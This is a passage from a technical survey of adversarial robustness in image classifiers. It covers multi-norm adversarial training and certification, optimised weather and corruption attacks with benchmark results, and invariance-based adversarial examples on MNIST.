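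3. Take one trial step for each norm. The l_infinity step moves every value by the same amount, the l_2 step follows the gradient itself, and the l_1 step moves only the values with the largest gradients.
4. Project each of the three results onto its own ball.
5. Run the model on all three and keep the one with the highest loss.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then train on the final image.

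If v_p is the steepest step for norm p and P_p the projection onto its ball, each round computes

δ_p = P_p(δ + v_p) for p = 1, 2 and ∞,

and then sets δ to whichever δ_p gives the highest loss.

The result always lies inside one of the three balls, but successive steps can move from one ball to another. For example, an l_1 step might change 30 values by 0.1 each, which is well outside the l_infinity ball. If the l_infinity trial step is chosen in the next round, its projection cuts those changes back to the l_infinity budget. Since the three trial steps share one gradient, MSD takes about twice as much computation as training against a single norm.

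Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". Their l_infinity budget was 0.03, slightly below 8/255. The 47.0% was a little too high, because union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy against any one of the norms, and the model's accuracy under l_1-AutoAttack was 46.5%.

MSD's advantage over "max" also disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained the methods at the usual budgets, with MSD reaching 43.9% and "max" 44.0%. Maini and colleagues had found "max" very sensitive to its settings on MNIST. Only 10% of the "max" configurations they tried gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. MSD may therefore be easier to train, even if "max" can match its accuracy.

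### Mixing two attacks

The union threat model makes the attacker choose one norm per image. An attacker could also spend part of each budget, for example by combining half of an l_infinity change with half of an l_1 change. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack. It uses the change

βa + (1 − β)b, with β between 0 and 1,

where a comes from one ball and b from the other. All such mixtures together form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both.

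Mixing the two perturbation types does not help an attacker against a linear classifier. The decision boundary is flat, so if both balls around an image lie on the correct side, every point between them does too. Neural networks are often close to linear near a given image. On CIFAR-10, the mixed attack lowered accuracy from 61.1% for the union of the l_infinity and l_1 balls to 58.0% for their convex hull.

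Mixtures of l_infinity changes with rotations and shifts are more damaging. They lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. This mixing can help an attacker even against linear models, because a rotation moves pixels instead of adding a pattern to them. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues proved in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) that, in a simple statistical setting, no linear classifier has more than trivial accuracy against an attacker who combines both kinds of change.

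### How much l_2 robustness comes for free

Croce and Hein used the convex hull to ask whether training on the l_2 norm is necessary. They asked how large the l_2 ball is in which a model is automatically robust if it withstands every change in the l_1 and l_infinity balls.

Without further assumptions, the answer is the largest l_2 ball that fits inside the union of the other two. To leave both balls with the shortest possible change, an attacker raises one value just past 8/255 and spreads the rest of the l_1 budget evenly over the other 3,071 values. With budgets ε_1 and ε_∞ and d colour values, that change has an l_2 length of

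√(ε_∞² + (ε_1 − ε_∞)²/(d − 1)) = √(0.031² + 11.97²/3,071) ≈ 0.22.

This is less than half of the usual l_2 budget of 0.5. For a linear classifier, however, the guarantee extends to the whole convex hull. The largest l_2 ball inside the hull has a radius of

ε_1 / √(ε_1/ε_∞ − α + α²),

where α is now the fractional part of ε_1/ε_∞. In this case ε_1/ε_∞ = 12/(8/255) = 382.5, so α = 0.5 and the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614. (The paper prints 0.6178, which does not match its own formula.) The usual l_2 ball fits inside with room to spare.

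A short calculation for a linear classifier with two classes shows where the number comes from. Let w be its weights and m its margin on some image, meaning how far the score is from the decision boundary. An l_infinity attacker can lower the margin by up to ε_∞ times the sum of the absolute weights. An l_1 attacker can lower it by up to ε_1 times the largest absolute weight. If the classifier withstands both, m is at least as large as each of these, so

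m² ≥ ε_1 ε_∞ × (largest |w_i|) × (sum of |w_i|) ≥ ε_1 ε_∞ × (sum of w_i²).

Dividing by the sum of the squared weights and taking the square root gives the l_2 distance to the boundary. This distance is at least √(ε_1 ε_∞) = √(12 × 8/255), again about 0.614.

Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear. The guarantee carries over only if one linear piece covers enough of the region around the image, so Croce and Hein treat it as a rule of thumb. The guarantee also ignores the valid range of pixel values. A corner of the l_1 ball changes a single value by 12, which is impossible in a valid image.

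Their experiments support the rule. They fine-tuned a network with several pairs of l_1 and l_infinity budgets whose product was constant. The l_2 radius guaranteed by the union alone ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, while the radius predicted from the hull was about 0.61 every time. The networks had similar l_2 robustness, as expected from the hull. When Croce and Hein tracked "max" and MSD training, the l_2 attack was almost never the strongest of the three.

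### Training on the two extreme norms

These results led to extreme norm adversarial training, or E-AT, which uses only l_1 and l_infinity attacks. For each batch of images, E-AT chooses one of the two at random, with probability

err_p / (err_1 + err_∞),

where err_p is the recent error rate under attacks in norm p. If the model fails on 90% of l_1 attacks and 50% of l_infinity attacks, it trains on l_1 about 64% of the time. Each batch needs only one attack, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for plain l_infinity training, 306 for MSD and 466 for "max".

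The table shows Croce and Hein's results, in percentages, for ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. SAT, from Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

| Training | Clean | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| l_2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
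| l_1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| SAT | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 |
| "avg" | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 |
| "max" | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

E-AT was not trained on l_2 attacks, but its l_2 accuracy is 66.4%, about the same as for "max" and MSD and only 2.3 points below the network trained on l_2 alone. Its union accuracy is 1.6 points lower than that of "max". All five multi-norm methods have a union accuracy within about two points of their l_infinity accuracy, so nearly all images that fail under the other norms also fail under l_infinity.

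Covering all three norms causes only a modest loss by this measure. If the norms did not conflict, the best possible result would be 48.1%, the l_infinity score of the specialised network, and "max" comes within about four points of it.

E-AT also works for fine-tuning a model already trained against a single norm. Croce and Hein ran it for three epochs on a very large CIFAR-10 network with l_infinity training. Accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% under l_1 attacks and from 66.9% to 78.2% under l_2 attacks, while l_infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. Starting from a model without adversarial training gave much worse results, so the earlier robustness seems to matter.

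On ImageNet, a single epoch of training raised one transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, with budgets of 4/255 in l_infinity, 2 in l_2 and 255 in l_1. The hull rule gives an l_2 radius of √(255 × 4/255) = 2, the same as the l_2 budget.

### RAMP and the loss of earlier robustness

When a model with l_infinity training starts to learn from l_1 attacks, it quickly forgets some of its l_infinity robustness. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found a large loss after a single epoch, and designed their method to limit it. They estimate the volumes of the three balls and work with the two largest, which at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are l_1 and l_infinity. Each training step then goes as follows:

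1. Attack every image once in each of the two norms.
2. Find the images that the model still classifies correctly under the l_infinity attack.
3. For these images, penalise the model if its predicted probabilities under the l_1 attack differ from those under the l_infinity attack.
4. Add the ordinary loss on whichever of the two attacked versions is worse.

The penalty in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It pushes the model to respond to the l_1 version of an image as it does to the l_infinity version, which it already classifies correctly, so that it classifies more images correctly under both perturbations.

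RAMP also trains one copy of the model on clean images and another on attacked images for an epoch, then compares how each layer's parameters changed. If a layer's two changes point in broadly the same direction, RAMP mixes part of the clean change into that layer's update. Otherwise it discards the clean change.

With the same starting network and the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, fine-tuning with RAMP gave a union accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT. On a smaller network the gain was larger, from 47.9% to 52.7%. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the best setting reached 44.6%, compared with 44.0% for "max", but that difference may be noise because repeated runs varied by about 0.6 points.

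The ImageNet comparison is harder to trust. Jiang and Singh report 29.1% for RAMP and 23.4% for E-AT on a transformer, but Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT on the same kind of transformer at the same budgets. On a ResNet-50, RAMP's 20.9% is below the 21.7% that Croce and Hein reported for E-AT.

RAMP has a clearer advantage when the l_2 budget is large. At an l_2 budget of 1.5, with the other two unchanged, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with E-AT had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for "max" and 37.1% for RAMP. E-AT does worse because the hull contains an l_2 ball of radius 0.61, and training on the two extreme norms does not guarantee robustness beyond that radius. E-AT's accuracy under l_2 attacks was also 25.5%, so the absence of l_2 from its training accounts for the whole shortfall.

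### Defences from 2026

The methods so far use one set of parameters to handle every norm. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead use a mixture of experts. Some layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a small component called the router picks one for each input.

Training separate experts for every norm would take a lot of computation, so Zhang and Wang get them from a curve through the space of model parameters. They train one model against l_1 attacks, with parameters θ_1, and another against l_infinity attacks, with parameters θ_2. They then connect the two by

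φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_1 + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ_2, with t from 0 to 1.

Each value of t gives a complete model along the curve. Training with MSD attacks adjusts the bend ω until models all along the curve are fairly robust. Models near each end do best against the norm used at that end, and those in between do better against l_2 attacks. Zhang and Wang pick four models from the curve, one for clean images and one for each norm. They copy only their three most sensitive layers as experts and share the other layers.

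They tested this on CIFAR-100 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Union accuracy was 18.23%, compared with 15.86% for ERMC, an earlier method that also uses curves between models, and 15.21% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75, the figures were 39.65%, 37.52% and 35.84%, in the same order. They did not compare against E-AT or RAMP.

The router gives attackers a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an l_infinity attack that steers an image to the l_1 expert while making that expert misclassify it. The attack reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 14.58%, compared with 19.71% under AutoAttack with l_infinity changes. If it kept to the usual budget of 8/255, the union threat model allows all its changes, so the true union accuracy is at most 14.58% rather than 18.23%. That would put the method below both rivals' scores, although nobody designed an attack specifically for those rivals.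 On ImageNet-100, the same attack left accuracy at 38.18%, still slightly above ERMC's.

For these results, Zhang and Wang took the precaution of accepting only experts whose accuracy in their weakest norm is within 2 percentage points of the best model on the curve. When they relaxed this limit to 10 points on ImageNet-100, accuracy under the standard l_infinity attack rose from 41.96% to 47.53%, but accuracy under the special attack fell from 38.18% to 15.67%.

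Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, take a different approach, which is to improve adversarial training in general. They treat the model's weights as random variables and prove a bound of the form

expected robust error ≤ robust error on the training set + a complexity term.

The complexity term depends partly on how strongly the weights correlate, which earlier bounds of this kind ignored by assuming independent weights. S2O therefore adds a penalty on these correlations, estimated from the network's activations. The bound applies to l_2 changes. The experiments cover several norms, but the penalty does not determine how to divide training between them. It could be combined with a method that does.

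### Certificates for several norms

All the union accuracies above come from attacks. Jiang and colleagues instead trained networks for certificates that cover the three balls together. Their method, CURE, builds on interval bound propagation, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network. For example, if one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, the first minus the second must lie between 0.1 and 0.5. Repeating this through every layer gives limits for each class score. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limit for every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

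Interval arithmetic can give very loose limits because it does not track how numbers depend on each other. Subtracting a value between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself always gives zero, but the method returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Interval bounds also work much better for l_infinity than for l_2. A box that contains an l_2 ball of radius 0.5 must let every value change by 0.5, so it includes a uniform grey square for every image. During training, CURE therefore searches for a damaging l_2 change, then applies interval bounds only to a tiny box around it. This gives up the guarantee during training, and a separate verification program checks the finished network. To make the same images certifiable in both norms, CURE also adds a penalty much like RAMP's, but applies it to the score limits instead of the predicted probabilities.

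The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentages, for budgets of 8/255 in l_infinity, 0.5 in l_2 and 1 in l_1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| l_2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| CURE, fine-tuned from l_infinity | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 |

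The fine-tuned network has the highest union certified accuracy, 29.3%, but misclassifies most clean images. These figures are not comparable with the 42% to 44% accuracy that E-AT, MSD and "max" kept under attack, because the l_1 budget is 1 here and was 12 in those attacks. The smaller l_1 budget also changes which norms matter in training. By the hull rule, robustness to both l_1 and l_infinity would guarantee an l_2 radius of only √(1 × 8/255), or about 0.18, so training could not leave out the l_2 norm as E-AT does. CURE trains on l_2 and l_infinity instead, and on CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy is higher for l_1 than for l_2, even though it never trains on l_1.

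Other methods also certify robustness to several norms. An earlier one by Croce and Hein covers every l_p norm with p of at least 1, but works only for small networks and fairly small budgets. Another uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image. Its guarantees hold only with high probability, and Jiang and colleagues consider it too slow for practical use.

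## What happens when fog, snow and blur are optimised against a model?

Tests on common corruptions usually average a model's accuracy over random settings of fog, noise, blur and similar effects. An attacker can instead search for the settings that make the model fail, which lowers accuracy much more than random settings do.

### The averaged test

The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of every photograph. Many also vary at random, so the fog, for example, differs from one picture to the next.

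Some corruptions are harder than others, so the test compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error is the average of the corruption errors for the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, and lower is better. Suppose that on one corruption AlexNet's error rates are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and a newer model's are 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%. The sums are 350 and 265, so the newer model's corruption error is 265/350, or about 76%.

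An ordinary ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7, with 78 for snow, 75 for defocus blur and 66 for fog. Much of its lead over AlexNet comes from being more accurate on clean images, so a relative version of the score subtracts each model's clean error first. If the clean errors in the example are 24% for the newer model and 43.5% for AlexNet, the errors added by the corruption sum to 145 and 132.5, and their ratio gives a relative score of 109%. ResNet-50's actual relative score is 105.0, which means that corruptions reduce its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

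ImageNet-C treats near and far objects alike, which real fog does not. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Their fog follows the usual optical model. If R is a pixel's original colour, L the colour of the fog and d the distance to the object, the new colour is

t·R + (1 − t)·L, with t = exp(−βd),

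where β sets the thickness. With β = 0.05 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 61% of its own colour and one 60 metres away keeps 5%. ImageNet has no distance data, so a separate network estimates the distances.

To check whether their focus blur was realistic, Kar and colleagues compared it with blur from commercial effects software. A model's errors on the two sets of images had a correlation of 0.80. Ordinary two-dimensional blur matched the software less well. The comparison included no photographs that were really out of focus.

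### Turning a corruption into an attack

The later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* makes 19 kinds of image change adversarial, as part of a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It writes the altered image as A(x, δ), where x is the original image and δ holds the settings of the corruption. The perturbation set is

{ A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε },

with p equal to 2 or infinity. The budget limits the settings and leaves the pixels free to change a lot. A bright snowflake on a dark coat may change a pixel by far more than 8/255.

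Blur is the simplest case. The attack mixes the original image with a blurred copy, and δ sets the blurred copy's share at each pixel. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the blurred copy. At the medium budget, the share can reach 0.3, so the pixel can rise to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. Its value rises by 0.4 for each unit of δ. If a higher value there would raise the model's loss, the attacker should use more blur, and the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is 0.4 times its gradient with respect to the pixel's value. The attack also smooths the shares across the image, so that neighbouring pixels have similar amounts of blur.

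Blur and the other attacks run PGD on δ instead of on the pixels. Each step backpropagates through the model and then through the rendering to find how each setting affects the loss. On ImageNet, the blur attack takes 40 steps, fog 80 and snow 100. The projection is easy because δ lies in an ordinary l_2 or l_infinity ball, however complicated the resulting set of images is. The rendering is the difficult part because every operation in it has to pass on a useful gradient.

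### What the attacker controls

The snow attack scatters points at random over an empty grid and uses a filter to turn them into flakes. The attacker controls each flake's brightness but not its position. In the earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the attacker also controlled the direction of the snowfall. The flakes became fainter during optimisation, so light snow with well-chosen settings did more damage than heavy random snow.

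Fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds. It fills a grid from coarse to fine, setting each new point to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, with smaller offsets at each finer level. The attack optimises the values that would otherwise be random to control where the fog is thick or thin.

JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to save space. The attacker changes each strength by at most 3/255 at the medium budget. Changing one strength adds a faint wave across the whole block. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop PGD, so the attack replaces it with a differentiable approximation.

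Elastic warping gives every pixel a small arrow and fills the pixel with the colour at the arrow's tip. If a pixel has value 0.2, its right-hand neighbour has value 0.6, and the arrow points half a pixel to the right, the new value is 0.4. The attacker chooses the arrows, and a smoothing filter makes neighbouring arrows similar so that the picture bends instead of breaking up. As with the one-pixel shift, a barely visible warp can cause a large l_infinity change if it moves a sharp edge.

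These attacks alter a two-dimensional image, whereas *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) places snow, rain and fog in a three-dimensional scene. It attacks optical flow, the task of estimating how every pixel moves between two video frames. The attacker can shift each particle and change its colour and transparency, but not its shape or basic motion. The attack's objective penalises large shifts.

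A flake has to vanish when it passes behind an object, and a sudden disappearance would give no gradient. Schmalfuss and colleagues therefore make its visibility

1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D))),

where d is the distance to the flake and D the distance to the object. For a flake 0.1 units behind the object, β = 250 gives a visibility of practically zero. That is the value for the final picture. For computing gradients they use β = 30, which gives about 5%, enough for the attack to notice that moving the flake forward would matter.

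Methods that resisted small pixel changes well were particularly vulnerable to the optimised weather. Even random snow disrupted some of them. Adding 3,000 flakes shifted the motion estimates of a network designed for robustness by an average of 10.3 pixels, compared with 3.3 for FlowFormer, one of the most accurate methods.

### How much does optimisation add?

ImageNet-UA's main score averages accuracy over eight attacks: snow, JPEG, elastic warping, pixelation, wood grain, striped noise, coloured polygons ("Kaleidoscope") and "Glitch", which turns the picture grey, cuts it into bars and shifts the colours within each bar. Fog and blur are not included. The table gives this score, its unoptimised version and the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C for six ResNet-50 networks. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup train on altered or mixed images without an attacker.

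| Training | Mean corruption error (lower is better) | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| against l_2 attacks | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| against l_infinity attacks | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

Models with a low corruption error also do well against random settings, but the two adversarially trained networks have the worst corruption errors and the best scores against optimised settings. Differences in clean accuracy explain much of this reversal. The l_2 network classifies 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Under random settings, the l_2 network keeps 77% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary network keeps 73%, so the l_2 network's lower score there reflects its lower clean accuracy,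 not greater fragility. Under optimised settings, it keeps 25% and the ordinary network keeps 2%.

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. The table below shows the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 test images, of which it classified 75.2% correctly without any attack. For the last column, the attacker optimised the settings against a vision transformer and then tested the resulting images on the ResNet-50.

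| Corruption | Random settings | Optimised on the ResNet-50 | Optimised on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 22.2 | 53.1 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

(The optimised attacks were evidently weaker here than in the main test, because they left an average of 13.2% over all eight attacks, compared with 1.6%.)

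Random snow within the budget is almost harmless, but optimised snow makes the model misclassify nearly every image. About half of that effect transfers to a model the attacker never saw, whereas JPEG changes hardly transfer. Kaleidoscope's random polygons fool the network even without optimisation, so a low score on it is little evidence about worst-case settings.

Random sampling remains much weaker than the gradient attack even with many attempts. In a separate comparison, a randomised grid search with 1,000 tries per image reduced accuracy to 74.1%, while the gradient attack reduced it to 7.2%. The paper does not name the model, but it cannot be the ordinary ResNet-50, which scores only 55.2% with random settings and no search.

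Random tries may find so little because the effects of randomly chosen settings mostly cancel. Suppose a corruption has 10,000 settings, each of which raises or lowers the model's margin by one unit, and their effects add up. The best choice lowers the margin by 10,000. With random choices, the total change has a standard deviation of only 100, so the best of 1,000 tries lowers the margin by about 320, or 3% of what is possible. A gradient gives the right direction for all 10,000 settings at once.

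Unlike Sparse-RS, a grid search does not build on earlier improvements. This comparison did not include a search like Sparse-RS on snow or fog.

### Do people still recognise the pictures?

The later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* used paid raters to test whether attacked images keep their label. The images came from 200 ImageNet classes. Four raters labelled each image by multiple choice or marked it as too corrupted, and the majority answer counted.

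The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images. The paper gives their average on attacked images as 91.2%, but its eight separate figures average 90.8%. They were right on 90.0% of Snow images, 92.0% of elastic warping images and 93.4% of JPEG images. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and the raters marked 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous.

These results support the claim that most pictures keep their label at the medium budget. Unrecognisable images cannot explain why an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6%. On Glitch, however, even a model as good as these raters would get only about 80%. The raters also answered multiple-choice questions, which is easier than picking one of 1,000 classes, as the models had to. They saw no optimised fog or blur, so we can be less certain that pictures keep their label under those two corruptions.

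### What the budgets mean

The medium budget is 15 for snow, 0.5 for fog and 3/255 for JPEG. These numbers measure different things, so we can't tell from them whether the snow attack is stronger than the fog attack. Even for a single corruption, the budget depends on how the programmer wrote the renderer.

The earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* calibrated each attack's budgets on ImageNet-100, using networks trained against that attack. The minimum budget was the largest at which such a network's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on clean images. The maximum was the point at which accuracy fell below 25% or people became confused. Between these limits, it chose six budgets whose accuracies best matched those for l_infinity attacks.

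This makes the attacks about equally hard for one architecture trained in one way. For a different architecture, snow might be easier and fog harder.

### Is rendered weather like real weather?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on ordinary driving photographs to label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's score on the 15 artificial corruptions, at medium severity, with its score on real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

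Across models, the average artificial score had a correlation of 0.759 with the real one. For snow the correlation was 0.867, although the artificial snow looks quite different from real snow. For fog it was only 0.349. Scores on artificial frost, which overlays a picture of ice, correlated better with performance in real fog, at 0.680. A model's score on its worst corruption correlated slightly better with performance in real conditions than its average score did.

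A developer can therefore learn something about a model's performance in real snow by testing it on rendered snow, but choosing a model by its score in rendered fog would be close to guesswork. These corruptions all had random settings. Optimising the settings could make the results less representative of real weather, because an attack may exploit quirks of the renderer that are absent from real weather.

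The more basic objection is that real weather isn't chosen to make a model fail. Kar and colleagues point out that most failures in real use come from natural changes rather than adversarial ones, and they designed their corruptions accordingly. The additive example above supports them, because its worst case lies 100 standard deviations from a typical draw and so would never occur by chance.

The reply is that rare failures matter in safety-critical systems. The earlier ImageNet-UA paper cites self-driving cars in bad weather as the reason for testing fog more severely than random fog does. A car that classifies ten frames a second will have a one-in-10,000 failure about every 17 minutes, and a test on a few random clouds per image could easily miss it. A model that really withstood all optimised snow within a budget would also withstand all random snow within that budget. But a low score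 shows only that bad settings exist, not how often they occur, so the optimised test can't replace the averaged one.

Some inputs do come from adversaries. Both versions of the paper mention advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. But someone who can edit a file doesn't need to make the change look like snow, unless a person might inspect the picture. Optimised corruptions are therefore best seen as a sample of the much larger set of changes this kind of attacker could make.

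### Several corruptions at once

A real photograph can be dark, tilted and oddly coloured at the same time. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, with or without an l_infinity attack. Each change has one setting, which PGD optimises within a fixed range.

The order matters too. Take a pixel with the value 0.9. Brightening by 0.3 takes it to the maximum of 1, and halving the contrast then gives 0.5. In the reverse order, the result is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so the attack searches for a good one:

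1. Keep a table of weights for how strongly each change belongs in each position.
2. Render a blended image in which every position applies a weighted mix of all the changes.
3. Adjust the weights along the gradient to raise the loss, and rescale them so that each row and column adds up to 1.
4. Read off the single order that best fits the table.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had 31.2% accuracy on ImageNet when the five changes were applied in random orders, and 20.6% when the orders were found by search. The next table shows how accuracy (%) falls as changes accumulate, using results from a separate set of runs.

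| Training | Clean | Hue only | All five changes | All five and l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| against l_infinity attacks | 62.4 | 38.1 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| against composed attacks | 60.0 | 51.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The zero in the first row doesn't show the effect of composition, since an l_infinity attack alone would also produce it on an ordinary network. The third column is more informative because it shows that training against l_infinity attacks made the network worse at handling colour, lighting and rotation than ordinary training did. The original label is also less certain to remain correct here than in the snow attack, because orange and lemon are both ImageNet classes and a change of hue can turn one fruit the colour of the other.

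*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) describes a web demonstration and leaderboard built by the same group. Users can change the strength and order of the corruptions and see how a model's prediction changes. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but 17.4% under the five composed changes. For the top ten l_infinity models on RobustBench, the rank correlation between AutoAttack and the composed attacks was 0.16 without the l_infinity component and 0.38 with it. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and these were all selected for high l_infinity scores, but the result gives no reason to expect the rankings to agree.

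### Foundation models

Many systems now build on foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from very large image collections. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six of these models, from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families, on nine corruptions. They corrupted each image at several strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the embeddings. A radius of 0 means the corruption has no effect, and 1 is the worst possible value.

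The tested models were generally not robust, and glass blur cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. The test searches for the widest spread, so it is closer to a worst case than an average is. It needs no gradients because each corruption has a single adjustable setting, and five evenly spaced values were enough to cover its range. This approach would not work for a snow attack that sets the brightness of each flake separately.

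Large-scale training helps with random weather. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a DINOv2 model's accuracy fell from 84.5% on clean ImageNet images to 67.2% in ImageNet-C snow and 72.9% in three-dimensional fog. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell further, from 80.1% to 44.3% and 58.8%.

Extra training on one corruption may help only with that corruption. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer further on blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Its accuracy on noisy images barely changed, and training on noise did not help with blur. Despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title, no attacker chose these corruptions.

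Optimised snow is much harder for foundation models than random snow. In ImageNet-UA, a large DINOv2 model had 14.2% accuracy under optimised snow, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 30.2% for a ConvNeXt network trained against l_infinity attacks. The 14.2% may overstate DINOv2's robustness, because it was measured with plain PGD. Under l_infinity changes of 4/255, the same DINOv2 model had 15.3% accuracy against PGD but zero against stronger attacks from AutoAttack.

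## Which changes should an attacker be allowed?

A perturbation set can be too small or too large. If it is too small, a model can pass the test and still fail on harmless changes outside the set, such as a one-pixel shift. If it is too large, it contains images whose correct label has changed. A model counts as robust when it keeps its prediction on every image in the set, so a model that labels the original image correctly must mislabel these images to pass.

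### When a robust prediction is a mistake

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied sets that are too large. Let f(x) be the model's label for an image x and O(x) the label that people would give it. Suppose the model classifies x correctly, and an attacker turns x into x* without exceeding the budget. The model can then go wrong in two ways:

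- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the prediction changes although the correct label stays the same: f(x*) ≠ f(x) and O(x*) = O(x). This is the usual kind.
- In an invariance-based adversarial example, the prediction stays the same although the correct label changes: f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x).

For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and a model that is too robust still labels it 3.

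Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases in MNIST by matching a test digit with the most similar training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts. They then made the test digit as similar to this match as the budget allowed. When only a few pixels could change, they grouped the pixels that differed between the two digits into clusters and copied only some of the clusters. Forty people labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

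Changes to a few pixels succeeded for 55 of 100 digits, and the successful ones altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The l_infinity changes succeeded for 21 digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and at a budget of 0.4 this changed the label 88% of the time. That budget lets an attacker dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which is nearly enough to hide one stroke and draw another.

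The next table shows the percentage of successful changes on which each of four models agreed with people's new labels. All four agreed with people on 99% of clean digits.

| Model | A few pixels | l_infinity, 0.3 | l_infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
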